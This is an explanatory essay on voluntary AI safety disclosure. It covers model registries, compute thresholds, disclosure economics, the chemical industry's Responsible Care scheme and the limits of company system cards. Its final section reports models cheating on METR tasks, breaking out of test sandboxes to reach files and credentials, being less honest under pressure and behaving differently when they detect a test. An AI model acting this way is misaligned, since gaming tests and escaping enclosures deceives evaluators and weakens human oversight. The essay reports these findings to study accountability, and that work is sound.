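# Voluntary, industry-run disclosure of AI model safety information and its limits for public accountability

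## What AI safety disclosure covers and who can act on it

In AI safety disclosure, companies that build AI models release information about what those models can do, what harm they might cause and what the companies have done to prevent it. Disclosure is mandatory if a law requires it and penalizes failure to disclose. Otherwise it is voluntary, and the company may stop, delay or narrow it. Many schemes are also industry-run, meaning that AI companies or their association design, fund or administer them. Public accountability means that outsiders can learn what a company did, question it and bring about a consequence.

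In the summer of 2023, outsiders had very little of that ability. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) described policymakers' knowledge of these models as "entirely a function of what the relevant companies have chosen to disclose". Several governments have since passed disclosure laws, but companies still choose much of what the public learns.

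### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or help someone attack a computer network, so its developer cannot list every use in advance.

Laws need a more precise threshold than "most capable", and lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations and a US framework set it at 10^26. They forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

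Compute is becoming a less reliable guide to capability, though. According to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, it worked well while pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, used 90 to 99% of the total. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, and the rules often don't count the compute these use. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported these remarks and McCandlish's view that a 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic now recommends a threshold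 of 10^25.

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a compute-based law covers a particular model until the developer volunteers the figure.

### What a developer knows

Capability tests measure what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, cites one in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Misuse tests measure how much a model would help someone who wants to do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Safeguard tests measure whether refusals, filters and access controls hold when somebody tries to get round them. Readers need the misuse results to interpret the safeguard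 results, because a weak filter matters little if the model is harmless. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, which describe a model, its tests, its risks and its safeguards.

A developer also knows what data and how much computing power it used to build the model. This information matters for both safety and competition, and companies often claim it as a trade secret.

Internal use is harder for outsiders to see, because it can begin long before a release or without one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that a misaligned or compromised model doing AI research inside its own company could manipulate research relevant to safety. The public can learn about internal models almost by accident. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026),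 which included a curve of how well the company's models had learned to predict text. Kaplan remarked that labs rarely share such data. The charts included three points for unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 pointed out in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above the strongest model Anthropic had released. Outsiders could see this only because Anthropic chose to answer a similar post by OpenAI.

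Safety disclosure can also cover incidents, in which a model causes harm or nearly does. A near miss inside a laboratory has no victim to report it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) include near misses in what developers should report. They point out that the public AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use.

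### Four audiences

Safety information can go to the public, customers, other developers or regulators, who can each use it differently. A customer who builds a medical chatbot on a model can switch suppliers. Another developer can look for the same flaw in its own model, and a regulator with legal powers can order a change. Members of the public, including journalists and independent researchers, can ask questions that the other groups have reasons to avoid.

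Most proposals and policies give different information to different recipients. Kolt and colleagues would send details of training and upcoming models only to governments, and would send information about risks, harms and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. To prevent free-riding, only developers that contribute information would receive any. The general public would get only the model cards that companies already publish. Companies make similar divisions in their safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers twelve of these frameworks. Three companies committed to ongoing public disclosure of risk assessments, while most only listed the areas of risk. Amazon offers in its framework to share information about threats with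 other developers and government agencies.

Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI taking part in the pilot, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Suppose an engineer at one of these six companies finds a phrasing that defeats a model's filter against questions about biological weapons. The company tells the other five and briefs a government agency. They may all respond sensibly, and the world may be safer as a result. But a hospital that runs its chatbot on the model does not know the flaw existed, and a reporter cannot ask how long it was there or whether the company knew before launch. The agreement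 lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to making AI safer, but warning customers or the public is not among them.

The Forum's reason for this is that firms will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. That seems a good argument for keeping an attack technique secret until developers have fixed the vulnerability, but a much weaker one for never disclosing that the attack happened. The Forum also reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it describes none of them, so readers outside those firms cannot check the claim.

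### The proposal for national model registries

A registry is a central collection of entries in a common format, one for each model, product or company. Governments keep them for drugs, pesticides and dangerous pathogens. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues proposed one for large AI models. Developers would file descriptions of their models confidentially with government, and deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful. They contrasted this with the then-draft EU law, which would have put model details in a public database.

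McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the idea out in detail, with Hadfield among the authors. A model would qualify if it met any one of these conditions:

- training with at least 10^26 operations;
- training on at least 10^14 tokens (words or fragments of words);
- at least 10^12 active parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model that are in use at one time;
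- training with at least 10^23 operations, where the data came mainly from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or where the model had demonstrably made entry to such a field easier.

The developer would file its identity and contact details, the model's size and general architecture, the computing power and hardware behind it, the amount, type and origin of the training data, and whether outsiders can download the model. It would also describe its security measures and post-release monitoring, the model's functions, and the methods and results of any tests it had run. It would file before giving the public access, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. A new version would need a full new entry if it exceeded the best earlier version in its family by about 20% in size, computing power or data.

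All this would go to a national government agency. The public could look up only whether a model was on the register. McKernon and colleagues argue for confidentiality because the entries would contain commercial secrets and the test results could help attackers find a model's weaknesses. They add that companies would resist a private registry less. They propose fines set as a share of annual turnover, but they rely more on the market for enforcement, since business users would have to verify that a model was on the register or face fines themselves.

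The proposal deliberately omits licensing and compulsory tests, on the ground that the science of testing was too immature to support standards. It acknowledges that a model can do harm before release, by escaping control during tests or through theft, but leaves pre-release registration for later because it would burden both sides. The three internal Anthropic models would therefore not be covered until release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing that companies notify government before a frontier training run. Regulators might eventually require a structured argument that the run was safe, or approve it in advance.

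### Five questions for any disclosure scheme

Registries, system cards and industry exchanges differ in so many details that a common set of questions helps.

1. **Who must disclose?** Under a voluntary scheme, nobody. Under a law, the answer depends on the threshold.
2. **What must they disclose?** A fixed list of items exposes gaps that a free-form document can hide.
3. **Who sees it?** The public, customers, other developers, regulators, or some mixture.
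4. **Who checks it?** Self-reporting means that the company chooses, runs and describes the tests of its own model. Verification means that someone who can see the evidence, and does not answer to the company, checks the claim.
5. **What follows if it is missing or false?** Possible answers run from nothing, through embarrassment and lost customers, to fines and a ban on sale.

Larkspur, an invented company, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in a country that has no disclosure law. On launch day it publishes a forty-page system card with scores on biology and hacking tests and a statement that its filters stopped 98% of dangerous requests. The card does not cover training data. During testing, the model broke into another firm's server. Larkspur told that firm and an industry association but left the incident out of the card.

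Larkspur published the card voluntarily and chose what to include, so readers cannot tell whether a missing test went badly or was never run. The public, customers and regulators see only the card, while the affected firm and the association also know about the break-in. Larkspur hired a testing company for a week to check an early version of the model, under a contract that let Larkspur edit the findings. This work may have been useful, but it does not count as verification because the testers answered to Larkspur. Suppose the 98% figure is misleading because Larkspur measured it on the same requests its engineers had used to build the filter. Researchers might discover this by attacking the released model, but nobody would be looking for the break-in. Larkspur would get some bad press, and would face no other consequences unless a general law against deceptive advertising applied.

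If the same country adopted the 2024 registry, Larkspur would have to file, the agency would set the list of items, and the company could lose its business customers and a share of its turnover for an omission. These are real gains, but the register would show the public only that the model was on it, which is less than the voluntary card offers. The agency would also receive the 98% figure just as Larkspur wrote it, because the proposal asks for the developer's own results and mentions audits only as something a registry might later make possible. The US register of dangerous pathogens, which the proposal uses as a model, has inspectors. Illinois's 2026 bill goes further on checking by requiring third-party audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies, as Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported.

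### Why disclosure is not yet accountability

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that outsiders can observe conduct (information), that a competent body can demand a justification (debate), and that the same body can impose consequences (judgment). Disclosure provides only the information, while debate and judgment depend on institutions that may not exist.

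Two of Rost's cases show the difference this makes. COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is a fairly simple statistical model that its owner claims as a trade secret. Anyone with statistical training could assess the model if the owner disclosed it, so forced disclosure would solve much of the problem. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices that use AI, receives Rost's top rating for accountability. It publishes summaries of its decisions, questions manufacturers through advisory committees and can take a device off the market.

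Frontier models are a harder case, since some can detect a test and change their behaviour during it. Rost concludes that even full access to a model and its training records would not be enough to establish what it will do. The ratings are one analyst's, and Rost concedes that six cases are not enough to separate the effect of very capable models from the effect of weak institutions. For voluntary disclosure, though, weak institutions alone seem a sufficient explanation, because if no body can compel a company to answer, it can withhold information about any model, however simple.

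According to Kolt and colleagues, a regulator needs secure storage, technical competence, resources with legal authority, and independence to use the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that having a mechanism for receiving incident reports does not mean having the capacity to act on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* bases its case for outside checks on the energy industry, whose internal documents recorded climate risks. The report stresses that it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

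In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A software blogger objected in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the day training began. But the blogger accepted that Anthropic had moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk made the claim more credible, but it did not give anyone outside Anthropic a way to check the dates.

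## What economic theory predicts, and what happened in the chemical industry

Economic theory gives one reason to expect companies to publish their safety results even when no law requires it. If a firm can prove how good its product is, and buyers take silence as a bad sign, every firm except the worst will choose to disclose. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out this argument, which economists call unravelling, in separate 1981 papers.

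Suppose quality runs from 0 to 100, with equal numbers of firms at every level. Each firm knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If every firm stayed silent, buyers would expect average quality and pay 50. A firm of quality 80 can get 80 by disclosing, so it does, and every other firm above 50 likewise discloses to get a price equal to its quality. Buyers can then infer that the remaining silent firms lie between 0 and 50, and they pay those firms 25. This leads a firm of quality 40 to disclose, along with every other firm above 25. The price paid to silent firms falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and the process stops only at the firm of quality 0, which gets the same price either way. If firms and buyers can follow this reasoning, they skip the intermediate rounds, and buyers assume from the start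 that any silent firm has the lowest quality.

This argument depends on four conditions that are all doubtful for AI models: disclosure costs little, every firm has results to disclose, claims can be checked, and buyers are suspicious of silence. If all four held, a missing biology test in a system card would effectively reveal a bad result, and a disclosure law would add very little.

### Why firms stay silent

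Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to economic models of voluntary disclosure in 1983. The main cost is often what rivals learn from the published information, which is why AI developers usually keep their training compute secret.

If disclosure costs c and firms with quality below some threshold t stay silent, the silent firms' quality averages t/2, so buyers pay them t/2. A firm at the threshold must earn the same whether it discloses or stays silent, since otherwise the threshold would be somewhere else. Disclosure earns it t − c, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

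With c = 20, the threshold is 40, and the bottom 40% of firms stay silent. A firm of quality 30 would net only 10 by disclosing, compared with 20 by staying silent. A firm of quality 50 would net 30 by disclosing, so it discloses. Once c reaches 50, practically no firm discloses. Buyers correctly estimate the average quality of the silent firms, but they cannot tell a firm of quality 38 from one of quality 2, which is the difference they most need to know when safety is at risk.

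In 1985 Ronald Dye instead dropped the assumption that every firm has test results. In his model, disclosure is free again, but outsiders cannot tell the share p of firms that have no results from the firms that are hiding theirs. Readers of the system card from Larkspur, the invented company, face the same problem when it gives no score for some test.

Two kinds of firm are now silent. The untested ones make up a share p of all firms, and their quality averages 50. The firms that tested and scored below t make up a share (1 − p) × t/100, and their quality averages t/2. Buyers therefore expect a silent firm to have this quality:

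[50p + (1 − p) × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (t/100)]

A tested firm at the threshold must again do equally well either way, so this expression has to equal t. Writing x for t/100 and rearranging gives (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0. The positive solution is x = (√p − p)/(1 − p), which simplifies to √p/(1 + √p), so t = 100 × √p/(1 + √p).

If a quarter of firms have no test results (p = 0.25), √p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.5/1.5 of 100, or about 33. A example with 100 firms gives the same answer. Twenty-five have no results and would average 50 if tested. Of the 75 that tested, a third, or 25 firms, scored below 33, with an average of about 17. The 50 firms that don't disclose therefore average about 33. That average is their price, so a firm scoring 33 gains nothing by disclosing.

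| Firms without results, per 100 | Threshold for silence | Tested firms hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 24 | 22 |
| 25 | 33 | 25 |
| 50 | 41 | 21 |

The first row is the most striking one. A single firm with an honest excuse gives cover to nine without one.

Not testing therefore benefits the whole industry, and sometimes the firm that skips the test. A firm that expects to score below the threshold would hide the result anyway, so by skipping the test it saves the expense and creates no document that a leak or a court could expose. It can also say truthfully that it has no evidence of a problem. A law could address this directly by requiring every developer to run a given test and to state that it had done so. That would bring p to zero and restart the unravelling, even if publishing the score stayed voluntary.

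### Claims nobody can check, and readers who trust silence

Verrecchia and Dye both kept the assumption that a firm cannot lie, but self-reporting does not prevent lying. If a firm of quality 10 can announce 90 at no risk, buyers have to discount every announcement, and a firm whose quality really is 90 has no way to stand out.

A company can mislead readers with accurate figures. Suppose a test is so noisy that any model is equally likely to get any score from 0 to 100. A company that runs it once will report 50 on average. If it runs the test five times and publishes only the best score, it will report 83 on average. Readers could correct for this if they knew about the other four runs. Choosing the prompts, model versions or sets of dangerous requests that give the best score has the same effect, and an outsider would need to see the company's records to detect it.

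The remaining assumption is that people treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in an experiment where a sender held private information and decided whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silent senders, at least when they did not get repeated feedback.

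Even mild trust of this kind can stop the unravelling. Suppose disclosure is again free and every firm is tested, but half the buyers assume a silent firm has the overall average score of 50, while the other half correctly infer t/2. A silent firm then earns (50 + t/2)/2, which equals t when t is about 33. A third of all firms can stay silent, and the threshold is the same as when a quarter of the industry has no results.

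An article on VoxEU, a site for economists' columns, concluded from this research that policymakers should help customers understand what it may mean when a company doesn't disclose something. This will probably be hard for AI, because people get little practice at it. A test result that a company withholds normally stays withheld, so readers seldom find out that they were too trusting.

### Responsible Care

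The US chemical industry had a voluntary, industry-run scheme and a mandatory public register at the same time, so researchers could use the register to check the scheme. The scheme, Responsible Care, began in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes an industry with a shared reputation problem. Between 1980 and 1990, the proportion of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another.

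The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which had about 180 member firms, made the programme a condition of membership. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed practices but not results. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a firm could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association, with no outside check required. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a firm that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

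Scholars disagreed about whether this could work. Optimists expected peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how to make lagging firms improve. Sceptics expected firms with poor records to join for the reputation and then do little, hidden by what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen" that makes all members look alike.

King and Lenox used emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted thousands of times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

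Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and so were large and well-known firms. Members improved more slowly than non-members in the main regressions, which controlled for size, visibility, sector and starting level of pollution. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compares each firm only with itself over time, but that method relies on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of these. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it did no good. They also say members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

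Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same ten years. The comparison with non-members undermines the conclusion that Responsible Care caused the large reductions among members. Without that comparison, someone looking only at members' totals might well have credited the program.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* addresses the biggest weakness in this evidence, which is that firms choose whether to join. A firm that finds it hard to cut pollution might join to get help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look less effective than it was. To deal with this, the study uses pressure on a firm's other plants, which can push the firm to join without directly affecting the plant being studied. For example, if local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for Dow as a whole. If Dow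 then joins, its Louisiana plant is covered too, but the New Jersey pressure should have no direct effect on the Louisiana plant's emissions.

Their working draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no average reduction in pollution per employee, with employee numbers standing in for output. The final version of 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme, equal to about four years of the sector's average progress. The method assumes that firms don't copy cleaner technology from one plant to another. Such copying would make the programme look better than it was, so it cannot easily explain a rise.

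The record on accidents is more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar approach to 2,963 plants and concluded that membership improved safety. One plausible reason is that an explosion stops production and injures the firm's own staff, which costs the firm much more than steady emissions do. Managers would therefore already want to prevent accidents, and would use good advice when the association offered it.

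### Adding outside certification

The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, changed the programme in 2002. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's criticism by saying that a modernized management system had replaced the old codes. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in the programme's reform. From 2005 the association required members to obtain certification from independent auditors by the end of 2007.

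*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found a similar result for accidents at 1,136 facilities.

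The scope of the audits probably explains much of this. According to a 2013 draft by Vidovic and colleagues, certification establishes that a firm has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but does not require a particular level of emissions. An auditor can truthfully certify a plant's system even if the plant pollutes as much as ever. The draft also gives a less damning explanation, which is that the programme had less to add because laws and regulations covered 75% of its original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

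The association publishes its own results and chooses how to measure them, which can make progress hard to track. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reported that hazardous air pollutants had risen 2% since 2017, alongside a 14% increase in the number of facilities reporting them. American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reported a 6% fall. The 2024 sheet also gave a 45% fall in sulphur oxide emissions, while the 2025 sheet gave a 39% fall in sulphur oxide emissions *intensity*, which normally means emissions per unit of output. Both sulphur oxide figures may be correct, but a reader cannot tell from them whether emissions rose or fell between the two reports.

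The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record Employee Safety Performance* (2026) describes members as three times safer than the chemical industry overall. But safer companies may be the ones that join, which is the problem Gamper-Rabindran and Finger set out to solve.

### The mandatory register

All the emissions studies above depend on the Toxics Release Inventory, a register that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run since 1987. The register differs from the original Responsible Care in nearly every way that matters for disclosure.

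| | Responsible Care before 2002 | Toxics Release Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose? | Firms that choose to join the association | Facilities in listed industries above set thresholds |
| What? | Progress on management practices | Quantity released of each listed chemical |
| Who sees it? | The association | The EPA and the public, facility by facility |
| Who checks it? | Nobody outside the firm | The EPA reviews data quality, but firms supply the figures |
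| What if it is missing or false? | Possible expulsion, never used | Legal penalties |

King and Lenox acknowledge this dependence. They studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Without the register, the public would have had only the firms' self-assessments, which went to the association.

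It is harder to establish whether the register itself reduced pollution. According to EPA figures, 21,669 facilities reported 3.3 billion pounds of releases in 2023, 21% less than ten years earlier. Releases to air fell 32% over the same period. However, Borst (2025), in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term*, reported that total releases rose by about 10% between 2021 and 2023.

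These trends don't isolate the effect of disclosure. EPA's *Trends in Releases* lists production rates, raw materials and pollution controls among the factors that affect the totals, and attributes most of the decline from 2013 to 2022 to metal mines putting less waste on land. Power stations report only if they burn coal or oil, so a switch to gas would lower the total even if no plant had responded to public pressure. It is also hard to compare emissions before and after the register was introduced, because consistent figures begin with the register. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had cleaned up mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. Published figures for each plant presumably helped the public to apply that pressure, but air pollution rules also became stricter in the same years. The register may have reduced emissions, and it made it possible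 to check who had reduced them.

Its main weakness is that firms estimate their own figures. The law accepts reasonable estimates and does not require plants to install monitors. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found one consequence in the ratio that facilities report to show how production changed from one year to the next. A plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 8 or 80 instead of 0.8. King and Lenox had used this ratio to estimate the size of facilities in earlier years, so careless entries by plant staff added noise to the leading study of the programme.

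The register also has gaps. EPA warns in its *2024 TRI preliminary dataset basic data files* that a facility may handle a toxic chemical without reporting it if the amount stays under the threshold. Firms can also claim some chemical identities as trade secrets. Companies revise and withdraw old entries, and EPA (2025) updates past years to match.

Legislators can close such gaps over time, an advantage a voluntary scheme lacks. A 2020 law automatically adds new PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals, to the register each year. EHS Today's *EPA Expands Toxic Chemical Reporting, Strengthening Transparency on PFAS Pollution* (2026) puts the number covered at 206 after the latest addition, with firms required to report amounts of 100 pounds or more.

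Governments can also cut back what they publish. Mulkey (2026), in *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark*, reported that the EPA had left cancer risk estimates out of its latest national air pollution data after including them for more than two decades. This data is published separately from the register. A researcher at the Union of Concerned Scientists had used the estimates to identify 23 sterilization plants whose emissions raised the risk of cancer nearby, and campaigners had used the resulting maps to push for tighter limits. People who live near such a plant can still look up what it emits, but the latest data no longer includes an official estimate of their cancer risk from those emissions.

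### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI developers share a reputation much as chemical firms did, and a disaster at one company could bring regulation on all of them. That gives them a reason to act together and to care about the industry's image as well as its safety. Their safety frameworks also resemble the Responsible Care codes in that each company describes the processes it will follow and sets its own thresholds. The certification studies are a warning for any plan to audit AI companies against their own policies, because a company can pass such an audit by faithfully following a weak policy.

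King and Lenox mention that a voluntary scheme set up by US nuclear operators had a better record. They cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who credited it with reducing the risk of accidents and pointed to special conditions: few companies, limited competition, and a government regulator that could punish offenders. The scheme twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete hard.

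A voluntary scheme is also harder to evaluate when an industry has few firms. Researchers could judge Responsible Care because most chemical firms stayed outside it and served as a comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a scheme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify. If half a dozen AI developers all sign the same agreement in the same month, researchers will not be able to do a study equivalent to the one of 3,606 chemical facilities.

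The comparison with the chemical industry is weakest on measurement. A regulator can add up pounds of emissions from different plants, weight them by toxicity and compare this year's total with last year's, but model risk has no agreed measure. One developer's score on a biology test cannot be added to another's filter success rate, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation among the field's weak foundations. Transparency scores for AI companies measure how much a company discloses, not how dangerous its models are. The worst outcomes are also rare, and King and Lenox did not use chemical accidents as a measure because accidents happen too seldom to reveal much about any one firm.

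A register for AI could still begin with counts, such as how many times a model broke into an outside system, how many days the developer took to tell the victim, or how many weeks a model was used internally before outsiders tested it. These counts don't require a science of evaluation, but the company would have to notice each event and decide to report it.

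## Safety reports that AI companies write about their own models

Most of what outsiders know about the dangers of a frontier model comes from its system card, a report by the company that sells the model. The format began as an academic proposal in 2019, when Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, suggested that developers attach a short "model card" to each model, stating its intended uses and how accurate it is for different groups of people. Models then usually did one job, such as recognizing faces, so a page or two was enough. In March 2023 OpenAI published a much longer system card with GPT-4, covering how people might misuse the model and what the company had done to prevent it.

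Governments then asked companies to promise such reports. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety tests. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the first version of the text applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, and the second only to models more powerful than the company's own best. Under either version, a company could release a weaker model without having to report on it.

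At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. They agreed to disclose how they applied these frameworks, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company decides for itself when that exception applies.

### One card, from test to publication

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026 and is more than 200 pages long. The two names refer to one model with two levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while only vetted people and organizations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions in fields such as biology and hacking.

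Anthropic chose the tests and ran most of them in-house. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets the thresholds. A model reaches the first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and said it was somewhat uncertain about this. Because both thresholds are verbal descriptions, no test score can establish whether a model has crossed one.

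The next version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November and raised the same difficulty. In one exercise, participants used it on a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model fell short of the CB-2 threshold, but asked what higher number would have met it. If Anthropic had named that number before testing, readers could use it to check the company's decision.

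A developer also picks which version of the model to test. Snapshots from different stages of training can behave differently, and a "helpful-only" version without safeguards answers questions that the released model would refuse. A low score on a weapons test may therefore mean only that the model declined to answer. Anthropic normally tested the final snapshots, chose between Mythos and Fable "depending on context", and labelled each result accordingly. Without those labels, a company could publish only accurate figures while taking its danger scores from the version with safeguards and its usefulness scores from the one without them.

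Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. They can give it better instructions, software tools, more time to think or more attempts. Suppose a model completes a hacking task on one attempt in five. A card that counts single attempts will report 20%, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, chance of succeeding at least once. Low effort makes a model look safer on hacking and weapons tests but worse on the coding benchmarks that attract customers, so a company has a commercial reason to try harder on the benchmarks. More thinking time doesn't always help. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to say that Fable 5 had done best on one test at "high effort", not "max effort". Testers who try only one setting may miss a model's best performance.

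Outside testers often have little time for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for its capability tests. It used five tasks and received no payment. It wrote that it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Scoring rules can change a result even more. METR often estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of these tasks. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, its time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR doesn't consider the test reliable for time horizons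 as long as the second figure. METR disclosed both figures, but a company could mislead readers without inventing anything by reporting only one.

The company then interprets its own results. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated online influence campaign, and the score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. It classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models and the targets were simulated people. Both are real weaknesses, but Anthropic knew the targets were simulated before it ran the test. If it treats every high score this way, the test can produce only reassuring or inconclusive results.

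Anthropic also published many unfavourable findings about its own model. Mythos 5.1 gave bad answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models had, and was less honest under pressure. An outside partner saw it exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to access. Readers can weigh these findings, but they cannot tell whether Anthropic left out other tests.

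In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's November card gives little or no estimate of how the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to look for signs that the model thought it was being tested and let that belief shape a substantive choice. It found these signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The missing estimate makes the card's most encouraging result harder to interpret. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials outside a deliberately weak test enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Some of that fall may reflect better behaviour and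 some may reflect the model recognizing a test, but the published figures don't separate the two.

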